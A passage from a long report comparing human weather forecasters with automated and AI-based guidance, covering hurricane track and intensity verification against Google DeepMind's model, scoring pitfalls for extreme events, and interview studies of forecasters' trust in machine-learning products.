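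One forecaster in one autumn is a very small sample, although the season should have helped him, because guidance on the Prairies is usually at its worst then. The routine also succeeded because a person had noticed where SCRIBE went wrong, and its author could revise the rules during the trial, though not retroactively. The trial shows well that a known, repeated bias is easy to correct and that the correction is easy to automate. The forecaster, the routine and SCRIBE all failed to predict whether a storm four days away would arrive on Thursday or Friday.

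### Snow and severe storms

Even observed snowfall amounts are uncertain, because snow depth depends on both how much water falls and how fluffy the snow is, and because observations are patchy. In the winter weather experiment described in the Weather Prediction Center's *WWE 2014 Final Report* (2014), participants had a map of observed snowfall for checking their forecasts. The map had a coarse grid and left out observations wherever a neighbouring grid point lacked valid data. Participants often found it inadequate and turned to another centre's analysis. This uncertainty makes it very hard to detect a 5% improvement by forecasters over automated guidance.

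Severe storms raise a different difficulty because most are much smaller than the area a forecast covers. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes on its verification website a model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but it could be very useful to a forecaster writing a public forecast for the region. Scoring a forecaster and a model on the same small grid squares would miss much of the forecaster's work.

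Recent studies of automated storm guidance mostly don't compare it with human forecasters. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026) tests learned post-processing of an experimental storm-scale ensemble, two to six hours ahead. The output resembles the outlooks that human forecasters issue at the US Storm Prediction Center, but the baseline is another automated forecast, based on rotation in the ensemble's rising air. Both types of learning method tested produced skilful guidance, but it is unknown how a forecaster would have scored on the same storms.

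In *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026), forecasters rated storm guidance from StormScope, a learned model, and gave it a median score of 8 out of 10 across 111 evaluations in a five-week testbed. These ratings record how good the forecasts looked to experts, but they don't show whether the experts would have made better ones.

### Are people most useful in extreme weather?

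Many meteorologists accept that forecasters add little to automated guidance on ordinary days, but argue that they are valuable when the weather is unusual. There is good reason to expect this, because post-processing corrects recurring errors and has few past cases of unusual weather to learn from.

The best evidence that forecasters improve on automated guidance comes from the Weather Prediction Center, where larger edits brought larger improvements. When its forecasters made small changes to MOS temperatures, they improved them by about 5%. When they made changes of more than 8°F (4.4°C), which they seldom did, the improvement was around 15%, and the change was usually in the right direction. Comparing cases by the size of the edit is fair because forecasters decided on their edits before anyone knew the outcome. But the baseline was MOS from a single model. Novak and his colleagues did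 not show that forecasters can make large, successful changes to the best corrected guidance, and they called for more evidence on that question.

Other results depend on what counts as unusual. On days when the temperature differed by at least 10°F (5.6°C) from the day before, forecasters at the 30 US stations did worse relative to the consensus than they did overall, with a value added of about −5%. In the year-long study by Mass and Baars, forecasters did best relative to MOS when temperatures were far from normal for the time of year. Both findings can be true, because a sharp change from the day before may bring the temperature back to normal, and a long heatwave may involve hardly any change from day to day.

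Both tests selected days by the weather that occurred, which can badly distort a comparison. Suppose that every morning there is a 10% chance of 80 mm of rain and a 90% chance of 10 mm. Over all days, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 17 mm. But if the weather service scores only the days on which at least 50 mm fell, a forecaster can get a perfect score by forecasting 80 mm every morning, because the score leaves out the false alarms on about nine mornings in ten.

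Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes a proper rule improper. Scoring only the days when extremes occurred ranks forecasters the same way as giving all other days a weight of zero. A newspaper does something similar when, after a flood, it praises whoever predicted the most rain.

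*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops scores that emphasise extremes without creating that incentive. A simple version keeps every day in the sample, but raises any forecast or observation below a threshold to the threshold before taking the difference. With a threshold of 50 mm, a forecast of 30 mm on a day with 20 mm gets no penalty, since neither amount is extreme. A false alarm of 80 mm on that day gets a penalty of 30, and a missed flood, with 30 mm forecast and 90 mm observed, gets a penalty of 40.

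The threat score also counts false alarms, so the Weather Prediction Center's three-inch results avoid the crudest form of this problem. They only partly support the claim about extremes, because forecasters beat single models at short range but only matched the corrected multi-model product. Heavy rain is rare, so two years of data could easily be too little to reveal a modest difference in either direction.

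*Extreme Quantitative Precipitation Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Sukovich, Ralph and colleagues, 2014) covers forecasts of extreme rain from 2001 to 2011. According to NOAA's summary, the Center's forecasts of extreme rain improved faster than its forecasts of smaller amounts. Models were also improving over those years, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the gain came from the forecasters.

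### Since learned models arrived

Automated guidance has improved since most of these studies. US forecasters now have the National Blend of Models, which combines statistically corrected forecasts from many American and foreign models. The National Weather Service began the project after a 2013 review criticised forecasts that did not match across office boundaries. A training module from UCAR, a university consortium, describes the Blend as a common starting point for local offices and notes that over long periods consensus forecasts beat both individual models and individual forecasters.

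*Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) found that a blend of two post-processed physics-based forecasts from ECMWF was about as accurate as the better of the two. Adding post-processed forecasts from AIFS, a learned model, made the blend significantly better.

A learned model can improve a blended forecast even when it is less accurate than the physics-based model. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026), a physics-based ensemble for the UK beat a learned one at every lead time for one of the thresholds tested, but a blend of the two beat either alone. A forecaster who picks the better of the two would therefore do worse, on average, than a blend that weights them by their past skill.

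Direct comparisons between forecasters and this newer guidance appear to be scarce. *AICON* (2026) describes how forecasters at Germany's weather service have compared the learned model AICON with physics-based and other learned models in their daily work since September 2025. The forecasters judge the model, but nobody scores their own forecasts against it.

*Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) provides indirect evidence on how much forecasters add. Giving a neural network the text of forecasters' discussions in addition to its numerical inputs reduced its average error for the change in wind speed over 24 hours from 10.13 to 9.46 knots, or 6.6%, across 1,150 cases. The discussions therefore contained useful information that the network did not get from its other inputs. That information may include both the forecasters' own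 insight and their account of other guidance they had read.

To separate the two, a weather service would have to save each forecaster's predictions from before and after they saw the learned guidance, then compare the accuracy of both sets with that of the guidance. The sample would need to include quiet days and enough days of severe weather to distinguish a real difference from chance.

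## Can hurricane forecasters still beat the best learned model?

The US National Hurricane Center scores its forecasters against the models, and in 2025 it included GDMI, the mean of Google DeepMind's cyclone ensemble, for the first time. GDMI predicted storm paths more accurately than the forecasters did at most lead times. The forecasters predicted wind speed about as accurately as GDMI in the Atlantic and more accurately in the eastern Pacific. They were also better at predicting very rapid strengthening.

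### How the Center scores a forecast

Every six hours the Center forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the storm, its specialists draw up a "best track", a smoothed history of the storm's central position and maximum wind. Track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, in knots. A forecast counts only if the system was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both at the start of the forecast and at the time it was for, so a forecast for Friday isn't scored if the storm dies on Thursday.

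The Center compares forecasters and models on identical sets of forecasts. Otherwise a model that made no forecasts for the hardest storm of the year would look better than it was. The Center also focuses on guidance that was ready before the official forecast was issued, so a GDMI forecast in its tables comes from an adjusted run six or twelve hours old. The forecaster has newer observations, but the comparison is still a fair test of what the forecaster did with the available guidance.

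A model must be available for at least two-thirds of the official forecasts to qualify for the comparison. GDMI qualified in 2025 but became available after the season had begun, so the comparison excludes the first two storms in the Atlantic and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

### The 2025 results

The table gives the forecasters' value added over GDMI, calculated from the average errors published for the Center in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). A positive number means the official forecast had the smaller error.

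| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific track | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −4% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| 24 | −18% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 36 | −20% | −4% | −2% | 7% |
| 48 | −19% | −7% | −6% | 10% |
| 60 | −22% | −4% | −11% | 21% |
| 72 | −22% | 0% | −16% | 19% |
| 96 | −2% | 1% | −37% | 9% |
| 120 | 3% | 7% | −28% | 15% |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that GDMI "slightly outperformed" the Center on Atlantic tracks from 12 to 72 hours, which understates the gap. At 72 hours the Center's official forecast missed by 81.4 nautical miles (151 km) on average and GDMI by 66.5 (123 km), an error 18% smaller. The difference looks slight on the Center's charts because they show skill relative to a simple baseline, which missed by 293.5 nautical miles. The official forecast scores 72% and GDMI 77%. Both errors are small compared with the baseline's,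 so even a large difference between them changes the score by only a few points.

Apart from GDMI, no aid in the comparison had a smaller average track error than the forecasters at any lead time up to 96 hours. At 72 hours, the forecasters' Atlantic track error was 21% smaller than that of ECMWF's physics-based model, 37% smaller than that of the GFS and 7% smaller than that of HCCA, the Center's weighted and bias-corrected consensus. Some of this advantage may come from GDMI, since the forecasters could see it. Their error at 72 hours was between those of HCCA and GDMI, as one would expect if they stayed fairly close to the consensus and moved part of the way towards the learned model.

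The results for intensity are different. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that GDMI had beaten the official intensity forecast across most forecast periods, but the Center's final Atlantic figures show it ahead only from 36 to 60 hours, by less than one knot. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time. Forecasters had a 14% advantage at 12 hours in both oceans, probably because of what they knew about the storm's current state. Dan Brown of the Center pointed out in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a November AFP report in The Straits Times, that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's structure.

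Other learned models were worse than GDMI at forecasting intensity. ECMWF's learned model also had smaller track errors than the official forecast across the two oceans combined in 2025, but it showed essentially no skill on wind speed. Local 10 attributes much of this to the model's training on a coarse archive of past weather, which led it to forecast that hurricanes would weaken too quickly. Google DeepMind added records of past storms' winds to GDMI's training data, and GDMI largely avoided the problem.

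These averages come from small samples, especially at longer lead times. The Atlantic track comparison includes 170 forecasts at 24 hours but only 59 at 120 hours, and the eastern Pacific comparison includes 157 and 49. The forecasts are also not independent, because the Center issues a new one for the same storm every six hours, and a model that gets the winds steering that storm wrong will tend to be wrong several times in a row. With the early storms left out, the Atlantic results come from at most 11 named storms and the Pacific results from at most 13, many of which did not last five days. A single long-lived hurricane can therefore change a season's average substantially. Hurricane Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors for days four to seven by roughly 20 to 30%.

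The forecasters' 3% lead on Atlantic tracks at five days therefore means very little, and GDMI's large lead at long range in the Pacific could be largely due to a few storms. GDMI's lead in the Atlantic from 24 to 72 hours is more reliable because it is based on more forecasts and is similar in size at every lead time.

### Rapid intensification

A tropical cyclone undergoes rapid intensification when its maximum winds rise by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. If this happens just before landfall, people on the coast may have prepared for a much weaker storm. The Center counted 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, which accounted for about 10% of its forecasts there, an unusually high share.

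According to Cangialosi and colleagues, official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 caught a larger share of these episodes than the models did in both oceans. They also had a higher critical success index (also called the threat score). But the Center began using learned models only in 2025, so a three-year average can't show how forecasters compare with GDMI. The earlier *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) includes GDMI and plots the same two measures for the Atlantic in 2025 alone. The forecasters scored higher than every model on both, and GDMI did about as well as HWRF, an older physics-based hurricane model.

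This is the clearest result in the forecasters' favour, but GDMI is the mean of Google DeepMind's ensemble, and averaging hides sudden changes. Suppose that half the forecasts in an ensemble strengthen a storm by 50 knots in a day and the other half by 6 knots. The mean rises by 28 knots, which doesn't count as rapid intensification, even though half the forecasts predict it. A forecaster who looks at the separate forecasts can see that risk. An analysis by Mark DeMaria, which Local 10 reproduced, scored the probabilities of rapid intensification that different systems gave in 2025. Google DeepMind's ensemble was the best of the systems tested at two to three days ahead, but it did poorly at shorter range. The forecasters may have beaten GDMI partly by using the ensemble's individual forecasts.

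Both charts also cover only storms that did intensify rapidly, so they leave out false alarms in storms that never did. This is a mild form of the forecaster's dilemma, because it favours whoever predicts rapid intensification most readily. In 2025 the Center made large errors on Jerry, which did not strengthen as predicted. A fairer comparison includes every case in which rapid intensification either occurred or was forecast. In that comparison, also for 2023 to 2025, the official intensity forecast had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific it was among the best only up to 36 hours, and some physics-based hurricane models and consensus aids did better beyond that.

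### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025. The winds steering it were weak, and its path depended on how soon it would develop, which was uncertain. KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reports that the models disagreed about its path a week before landfall, and that GDMI correctly predicted both the path and the category 5 strength. The GFS predicted that the storm would turn away before reaching Jamaica.

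*2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a set of slides by Reinhart, a senior hurricane specialist at the Center, gives the Center's forecasts for Melissa. Five days before landfall, when Melissa had winds of 40 knots, forecasters predicted that it would be a category 4 hurricane with winds of 125 knots over western Jamaica. The track they predicted four days before landfall was off by just 11 nautical miles (20 km). Almost three days before landfall, when Melissa was a category 1 hurricane, they forecast that it would make landfall as a category 5. The Center had never before predicted category 5 for a storm that was so weak at the time of the forecast.

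Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October with winds of 160 knots (296 km/h), equalling the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. It killed 45 people in Jamaica and 93 across the Caribbean, according to preliminary figures.

The official five-day track forecasts missed by about 100 nautical miles on average, roughly half the Center's usual error. Reinhart describes GDMI's track errors as comparable to or slightly smaller than the official ones, and much smaller than those of any other single model. The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance, including GDMI, up to 96 hours ahead, so the forecasters did more than copy the learned model's wind speeds.

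GDMI seems to have helped by giving the Center's forecasters confidence that Melissa would strengthen rapidly. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reported for CNN that they cited the model at the time as a reason to expect this. They had some grounds for relying on a new model. Norcross (2026), in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, writes that Google had let users run it on past storms before the season, and that it steadily gained credibility in the months before Melissa.

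The company goes further, stating that its model enabled the Center to issue the advance warning. In their preview, Cangialosi and colleagues credit improved physics-based hurricane models as well as learned ensembles. Nobody recorded what the forecasters would have predicted without GDMI, so neither account can be checked directly.

Observations also mattered more as the storm approached. On the morning before landfall, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) described a clear eye 10 nautical miles wide, cloud tops colder than −80°C and a falling central pressure that aircraft had measured. Forecasters can use such evidence immediately, before the next model run can include it.

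Melissa shows that forecasters and a learned model can do very well together, but it is only one storm, and people remember it because the forecast succeeded. Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, told CNN that performance over a whole season matters more. In the same season, the Center made large errors in forecasting Hurricane Humberto's intensity while the storm was strengthening rapidly.

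### The paper in *Nature*

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners published a paper on the model in *Nature*. Google DeepMind reports in *WeatherNext* (2026) that the model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. This gain of about a day applies to track, intensity and the extent of strong winds, and the company says it would have taken a decade at past rates of progress.

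The researchers trained a single model to predict both a storm's track and its intensity. It learned the large-scale winds that steer storms from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data, and how strong storms become from records of almost 5,000 past storms. Forecasters had previously relied on separate models for track and intensity, because simulating a hurricane's core with physics requires a very fine grid. The learned model works with data on a 28 km grid, which is far too coarse to show an eye like Melissa's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is still an open research question how the model predicts intensity so well from such data.

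The main test used storms from 2023 and 2024 that had already happened. Real-time results from 2025 are a harder test, because developers can't adjust a model to suit storms that haven't formed yet. The company's headline charts compare the model's track forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its intensity forecasts with the HWRF model. A one-day gain over those systems doesn't show how much the model improves on human forecasters.

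In the Center's tables for the Atlantic in 2025, GDMI's 48-hour track forecasts were about as accurate as the official 36-hour forecasts, a lead of 12 hours. The lead was about nine hours at three days, and there was none at five days. In the eastern Pacific, GDMI's four-day forecasts were nearly as accurate as the official three-day ones, a lead of about 20 hours. These rough estimates compare slightly different sets of forecasts, since fewer storms last long enough to count at longer range.

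The evaluators and developers partly overlap. Cangialosi and Martinez, who helped write the Center's verification report, also co-wrote the paper. So did James Franklin, a retired branch chief at the Center whose analyses supply most of the early figures for 2026. Calculating track error involves little judgment, but a repeat of the calculations by someone outside the project would still be useful.

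### The 2026 season

Franklin's preliminary figures run to 6 September and combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that GDMI again had the smallest track errors of any publicly available guidance. Its errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecast, with the largest difference at five days. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the forecasters', and HCCA's were the most accurate.

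This second year matters because when a dozen models are ranked at the end of a season, part of the winner's lead is usually luck. A forecaster who decided after 2025 to trust GDMI most for track forecasts would have been right again in 2026, at least up to early September. The two years are not perfectly comparable, because in September 2025 Google replaced the program that finds storms in the model's output, and for 2026 it enlarged the ensemble from 50 forecasts to as many as 1,000.

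The combined figures are also weak evidence about forecasts in the Atlantic. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms there for the whole year and only one hurricane, Isaias, which formed after Franklin's cut-off date. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026), and the central Pacific had eight tropical cyclones, including some that had crossed from the east. The Center published its full tables for 2025 at the end of March 2026, so complete figures for 2026 will probably not appear before spring 2027.

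Average error doesn't measure how steady a model's forecasts are from one to the next. Hurricane Lowell brushed the westernmost islands of Hawaii in early September. In the three days before its closest approach, the expected track shifted well to the east and suddenly put Kauaʻi and Niʻihau at risk of a direct hit. GDMI had much smaller track errors for Lowell than the official forecast or any other model, but its early forecasts jumped back and forth before settling on the eastward shift, while the Center's moved gradually east.

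Franklin plotted successive forecasts of where Lowell would be at its closest approach to Hawaii. He thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner than GDMI, and with steadier timing. The average errors seem to contradict this because they cover Lowell's whole life, including days when it was far from land. An emergency manager on Kauaʻi would have cared mainly about the forecasts Franklin plotted.

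### Is steadiness worth some accuracy?

Forecasters at the Center avoid sudden changes to their forecasts. If a model moves a storm 100 km between runs, they wait to see whether the change persists before fully adopting it. Local 10 notes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Michael Brennan, the Center's director, named continuity as one of the main things human forecasters provide.

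The Center measures consistency by how much a forecast for four or five days ahead changes from one cycle to the next. From 2023 to 2025, official track forecasts in both oceans were steadier and more accurate than the GFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, the UK model and HCCA. They were also steadier than the plain consensus, which was about as accurate. Compared with these aids, then, the forecasters seem to have lost almost no accuracy by being steadier. The comparison doesn't include GDMI, which is the mean of an ensemble. It should change less between runs than a single forecast does, because the random changes in its members partly cancel out. Judging by Lowell, it can still jump, but one storm is too little evidence of its usual behaviour.

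Some steadiness in the forecast track improves accuracy. Suppose a new model run moves a track 100 km closer to an island, and experience suggests that about 40 km of such a shift usually remains after later runs. The best forecast moves the track 40 km, which is steadier and more accurate than moving it the full 100 km. But if the forecaster moves it only 20 km to avoid alarming people, the published track is 20 km from where the forecaster expects the storm to go. The forecaster expects to move it another 20 km at the next cycle, and is withholding information that the island could use.

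A forecast that uses everything the forecaster knows should be as likely to move left as right at the next update. A long run of small moves in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is changing the forecast by less than the evidence warrants. The Center's gradual eastward shift for Lowell fits that pattern, but a series of new observations that each supported a track further east could also explain it. The Center could use its archive to test whether one change in the official track helps to predict the next.

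One reason to change the forecast track slowly is that some decisions based on it are hard to reverse. If a county orders an evacuation, cancels it and then orders it again, it loses time, and residents may stop listening. But waiting can do as much harm. The Center issues hurricane warnings about 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds, so a forecaster who waits one six-hour cycle to confirm a real shift has used up a sixth of that time. It therefore makes sense to be slower to remove a place from the danger area than to add one. Forecasters might serve officials better still by moving the track promptly and explaining how uncertain it is, especially since a large ensemble can estimate that uncertainty for each storm.

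Cangialosi and colleagues state that consistency gives users a more stable basis for decisions. That claim could be tested by studying how officials and residents react to jumpy forecasts, but they cite no study of users. Favoring consistency was easy to defend while the steadiest forecast was also about the most accurate. It needs better evidence now that forecasters may be passing up a 15 to 18% reduction in track error. Steadiness surely explains only part of that gap, because forecasters also blended GDMI with less accurate models and had good reason in 2025 to be cautious about a model in its first season.

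### What counts as beating a model

When the official forecast is more accurate than GDMI, the forecasters have usually had GDMI's help. Their success with Melissa's winds is therefore evidence of how well forecasters do with a learned model and many other aids, but not of how well they would do alone. Cases where GDMI is more accurate are easier to interpret. The forecasters could have issued GDMI's Atlantic tracks unchanged, which would have reduced their average error at 24 to 72 hours. Their departures from GDMI, whatever the reason, made those track forecasts worse on average.

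Forecasters were not necessarily wrong to change GDMI's tracks in 2025, because in June nobody knew how the season would turn out. They knew more by 2026, so the same changes are harder to justify in GDMI's second season unless the forecaster can say what the model has got wrong.

The model has had human help too. It was trained on storm records produced by experts who analysed each storm afterwards. The version in the Center's tables is also adjusted to start from the position and strength that forecasters have just estimated. If they misjudge a storm's current winds by 10 knots, the adjustment carries that error into GDMI's forecast.

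The consensus aids that have included GDMI since 2026 are a more useful benchmark than GDMI alone. Forecasters beat GDMI on intensity for Isaias, but an automatic blend of GDMI and other models might have done so too. A harder test is whether the official forecast is more accurate than the best blend a program could have produced by the same deadline. On Atlantic tracks in 2025, forecasters were more accurate than HCCA at every lead time except five days. HCCA was more accurate than forecasters on intensity in 2026, though the figures are complete only to early September.

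## What makes forecasters trust or distrust learned guidance?

When GDMI arrived in 2025, forecasters at the Hurricane Center had to decide how far to trust it before it had a track record. A model's accuracy determines how much forecasters should rely on it, but how much they do also depends on what they have seen of it, what their colleagues say and how much time they have. The most detailed evidence comes from interviews with American forecasters, which began before any large forecasting centre had put a learned model into service.

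### Interviews about two storm products

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022 for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*. Each forecaster came from a different local office and spoke online for about an hour and a half. They had between one and 29 years of experience. Seven were general forecasters, four were lead forecasters and five were science and operations officers, who help bring new tools into their offices.

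Each forecaster reviewed one of two experimental products they had never seen before. Seven reviewed the probability of hail at least 2.54 cm (one inch) across, produced by a random forest, a method that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The other nine reviewed a neural network's estimate of storm mode, which is whether a storm will be a supercell (a long-lived rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. Storm mode matters because each type brings different hazards. Both products forecast up to 36 hours ahead and use the output of physics-based models, so they are a form of post-processing. That probably makes them easier to judge than a learned model of the whole atmosphere, because a forecaster can compare them with the physics-based forecast they are based on.

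Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 features of guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning about a new product and once for using it on shift. At least half considered it essential in both settings to know how the guidance fails, how well it has verified and how it compares with other guidance. They also wanted to know its inputs, check it against observations and explore the output themselves. While learning, they wanted past cases, details of the training data and reasons why the guidance works or fails, but on shift they wanted to compare it with similar guidance for the same hour and see how its forecast had changed over time.

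The interview began with a difficult severe-storm forecast the forecaster had recently made, so that the answers would draw on a real shift. The researchers then showed a slide with a short description of the product and sample maps, and asked how trustworthy it seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. Next, the forecaster opened six virtual sticky notes, each linked to a slide about one aspect of the product. They thought aloud while reading and moved each note to a panel marked "decrease", "no impact" or "increase". At the end, they rated the product again.

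| Information shown | Lowered trust | No effect | Raised trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning technique | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Training | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Verification | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Developers | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Interactive maps (storm mode only) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Results with a second physics-based model (storm mode only) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Comparison with the Storm Prediction Center's hail forecast (hail only) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

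The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three of the hail reviewers declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

Of the 94 judgements in the table, 71 raised trust and only three lowered it. This is hard to interpret because the researchers did not show anyone a poor product. Forecasters may have been responding to the amount of information rather than its content, in which case slides about a mediocre hail forecast would have raised the ratings just as much. Giving half the participants a version with worse verification scores would test this. Politeness may also have raised the ratings, since two researchers sat through each interview, although the products' developers took no part in collecting or analysing the data.

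Many forecasters began by comparing the sample maps with their own understanding of how storms develop. Those who gave middling or high first ratings often said that the two matched. This is a sensible first check, but it favours guidance that agrees with the forecaster, from which they can learn least. One forecaster who gave the storm-mode product an 8 because it matched their understanding added that a mismatch would not have made it wrong.

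### Attitudes to AI in general

A second article, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024), draws on the same 16 interviews and on 13 more about coastal fog, which the team held between December 2022 and July 2023. The fog interviews followed the same general design, with a prototype neural network as the product. The article analyses only the answers to four general questions about AI, so it doesn't show which facts about the fog product changed forecasters' minds.

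To find out whether the label "AI" puts forecasters off, the researchers randomly selected 12 of the 29 forecasters, called the product "new guidance" when interviewing them, and told them only at the end that it used machine learning. None of the 12 said this made them think less of the product. Several did not care as long as it verified well, and some were more enthusiastic. One said they would probably assume that a product with machine learning was better than one without, but admitted that this was not the right way to think about it.

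The test was imperfect because both versions named the technique as a convolutional neural network. Nobody in the early interviews realised this meant AI, but many in the later ones did. Cains and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between the two versions in how forecasters assessed the storm products, but with ten people in one group and six in the other, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

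A larger survey, *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It covered 133 participants in a 2021 testbed, including researchers and students as well as forecasters. Harrison and colleagues ran it because developers had the impression that forecasters were reluctant to adopt machine learning, perhaps due to its opacity. Participants judged machine-learning products in much the same way as other guidance. Views differed more clearly by profession, with forecasters, researchers and academics disagreeing about what makes a new product succeed. Developers who rely on their own idea of what earns trust may therefore misjudge what forecasters need.

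None of the 29 forecasters interviewed by Wirz and colleagues opposed using AI in forecasting. The researchers warn that people who dislike new guidance may have declined to take part, and that others may not have wanted to criticise it in front of them. The first problem is likely, because the researchers moved on to another office whenever one had no interested forecaster. Some interviewees knew almost nothing about AI, many had read papers or tried a product, and two had studied machine learning in graduate school. Those interviewed later had more hands-on experience and more reservations, though they still supported using AI.

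Forecasters hoped for faster guidance, finer detail, better bias correction and better recognition of patterns in large datasets. They worried that learned guidance would miss rare extremes and change abruptly from one run to the next, and that people would be tempted to use it beyond the conditions it was trained on. One forecaster with a background in machine learning said they would trust a physics-based model over a learned one for extremes, because the learned model might have only one example for a given county. Many also mentioned the fear that AI would replace forecasters, though they considered better forecasts for the public more important.

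Some of the optimism rested on misunderstandings. Several forecasters thought that a learned model keeps learning from its mistakes as it runs. Developers usually train a model once and then leave it fixed, though they may retrain it occasionally. A forecaster who expects the model to correct itself may stop correcting for a bias that remains. Another forecaster valued AI because they thought it was free of human bias, but the storm-mode network learned from storm images that people had labelled by hand, and experts often disagree about such labels.

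### Track record and personal experience

Verification scores raised more forecasters' trust than any other item shown to all 16. The two whose trust did not change said they lacked enough information to interpret the statistics. A third read the hail product's results correctly but was unsure about them, because the product seemed to do well with low-probability events, which guidance usually handles badly. Good scores can apparently make forecasters doubt their own reading when the scores contradict what they know of other models.

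Scores also leave out much of what forecasters want to know. One forecaster described building a mental library of which models do best in which weather patterns. A national average combines many patterns and regions, so it can't show how the guidance performs on the kind of storm approaching a forecaster's own area.

Forecasters therefore insist on trying guidance themselves. One raised the hail product's rating from 2 to 8 after reading the slides but still would not trust it completely, having seen only about two cases. Another said that their trust in new guidance would increase only after multiple cases, not after one or two uses. Cains and colleagues conclude that trust develops in three overlapping phases. Forecasters first learn about the product, then explore it away from their forecasting duties, and finally watch how it performs in real weather before they rely on it.

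A forecaster's own experience with a tool can mislead when it covers few cases. Suppose a good tool is right on 80% of storm days and a poor one on 60%, and a forecaster tries each on five days. The poor tool has about a one-in-three chance of being right on at least four days, and the good tool has about a one-in-four chance of being right on three or fewer. Over 25 days, the poor tool's chance of being right at least 80% of the time falls to about 3%, but a forecaster may need years to see 25 days of large hail in one area.

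Archived cases can help forecasters judge a new product sooner, and those in the interviews wanted to examine its predictions for such cases. When Google opened its cyclone model's forecasts to the public in June 2025, it included predictions for past storms. Forecasters must choose the cases fairly, because a developer's favourite storms are poor evidence of how the model ordinarily performs. Frequent updates are another difficulty. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told NPR in a story that KJZZ carried in October 2026 that developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, while physics-based models change once a year at best. He considers this a great advantage, and it is one for accuracy, but forecasters who base their trust on many cases may find that most of those cases come from an older version.

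### Training data and inputs

Forecasters wanted to know whether the training data covered their own region and enough different kinds of weather. One trusted the storm-mode product less because its training data seemed to cover too short a period to include some seasonal or climatic variations. Others trusted a product more when they recognised the physics-based models behind it.

The developers trained the storm-mode network on output from one physics-based model, WRF, and then applied it to another, the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR). Forecasters reacted to this in opposite ways. Two trusted the network less because it had never been trained on HRRR data. Four trusted it more, partly because its storms appeared where they would expect them from their experience with the HRRR. The two sceptics' concern was sound in general, because a network can learn the peculiarities of one model's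 storms. The other four had evidence that the transfer had worked, but only from the examples on the slide.

Forecasters also disagreed about the hand-labelled storm images. Several liked knowing that humans had taken part in the training. One pointed out that experts label storms inconsistently, while another accepted some uncertainty but thought a competent labeller would make the product more trustworthy.

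Knowing a model's inputs helps forecasters investigate a surprising forecast. One forecaster didn't expect the high supercell probability shown behind the main line of storms, and wanted to check whether a track of strong rotation in the underlying model had caused it. In *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) propose calling a model "interpretable" if people can understand its workings without extra methods, and "explainable" if they can understand them with methods applied afterwards. A list of inputs doesn't make a model interpretable or explainable, because it doesn't show how the model weighs them. Two of the hail reviewers made this objection and left their assessment unchanged.

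Seeing a list of a product's inputs might also lead a forecaster to check less. One forecaster said that knowing how a product combined the usual storm ingredients would save time, because they would no longer need to look at each ingredient separately. That would help on a busy shift, but a forecaster who skipped this check could miss that the product had combined the ingredients badly. Greater understanding of a product could therefore lead to automation bias.

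### Developers and colleagues

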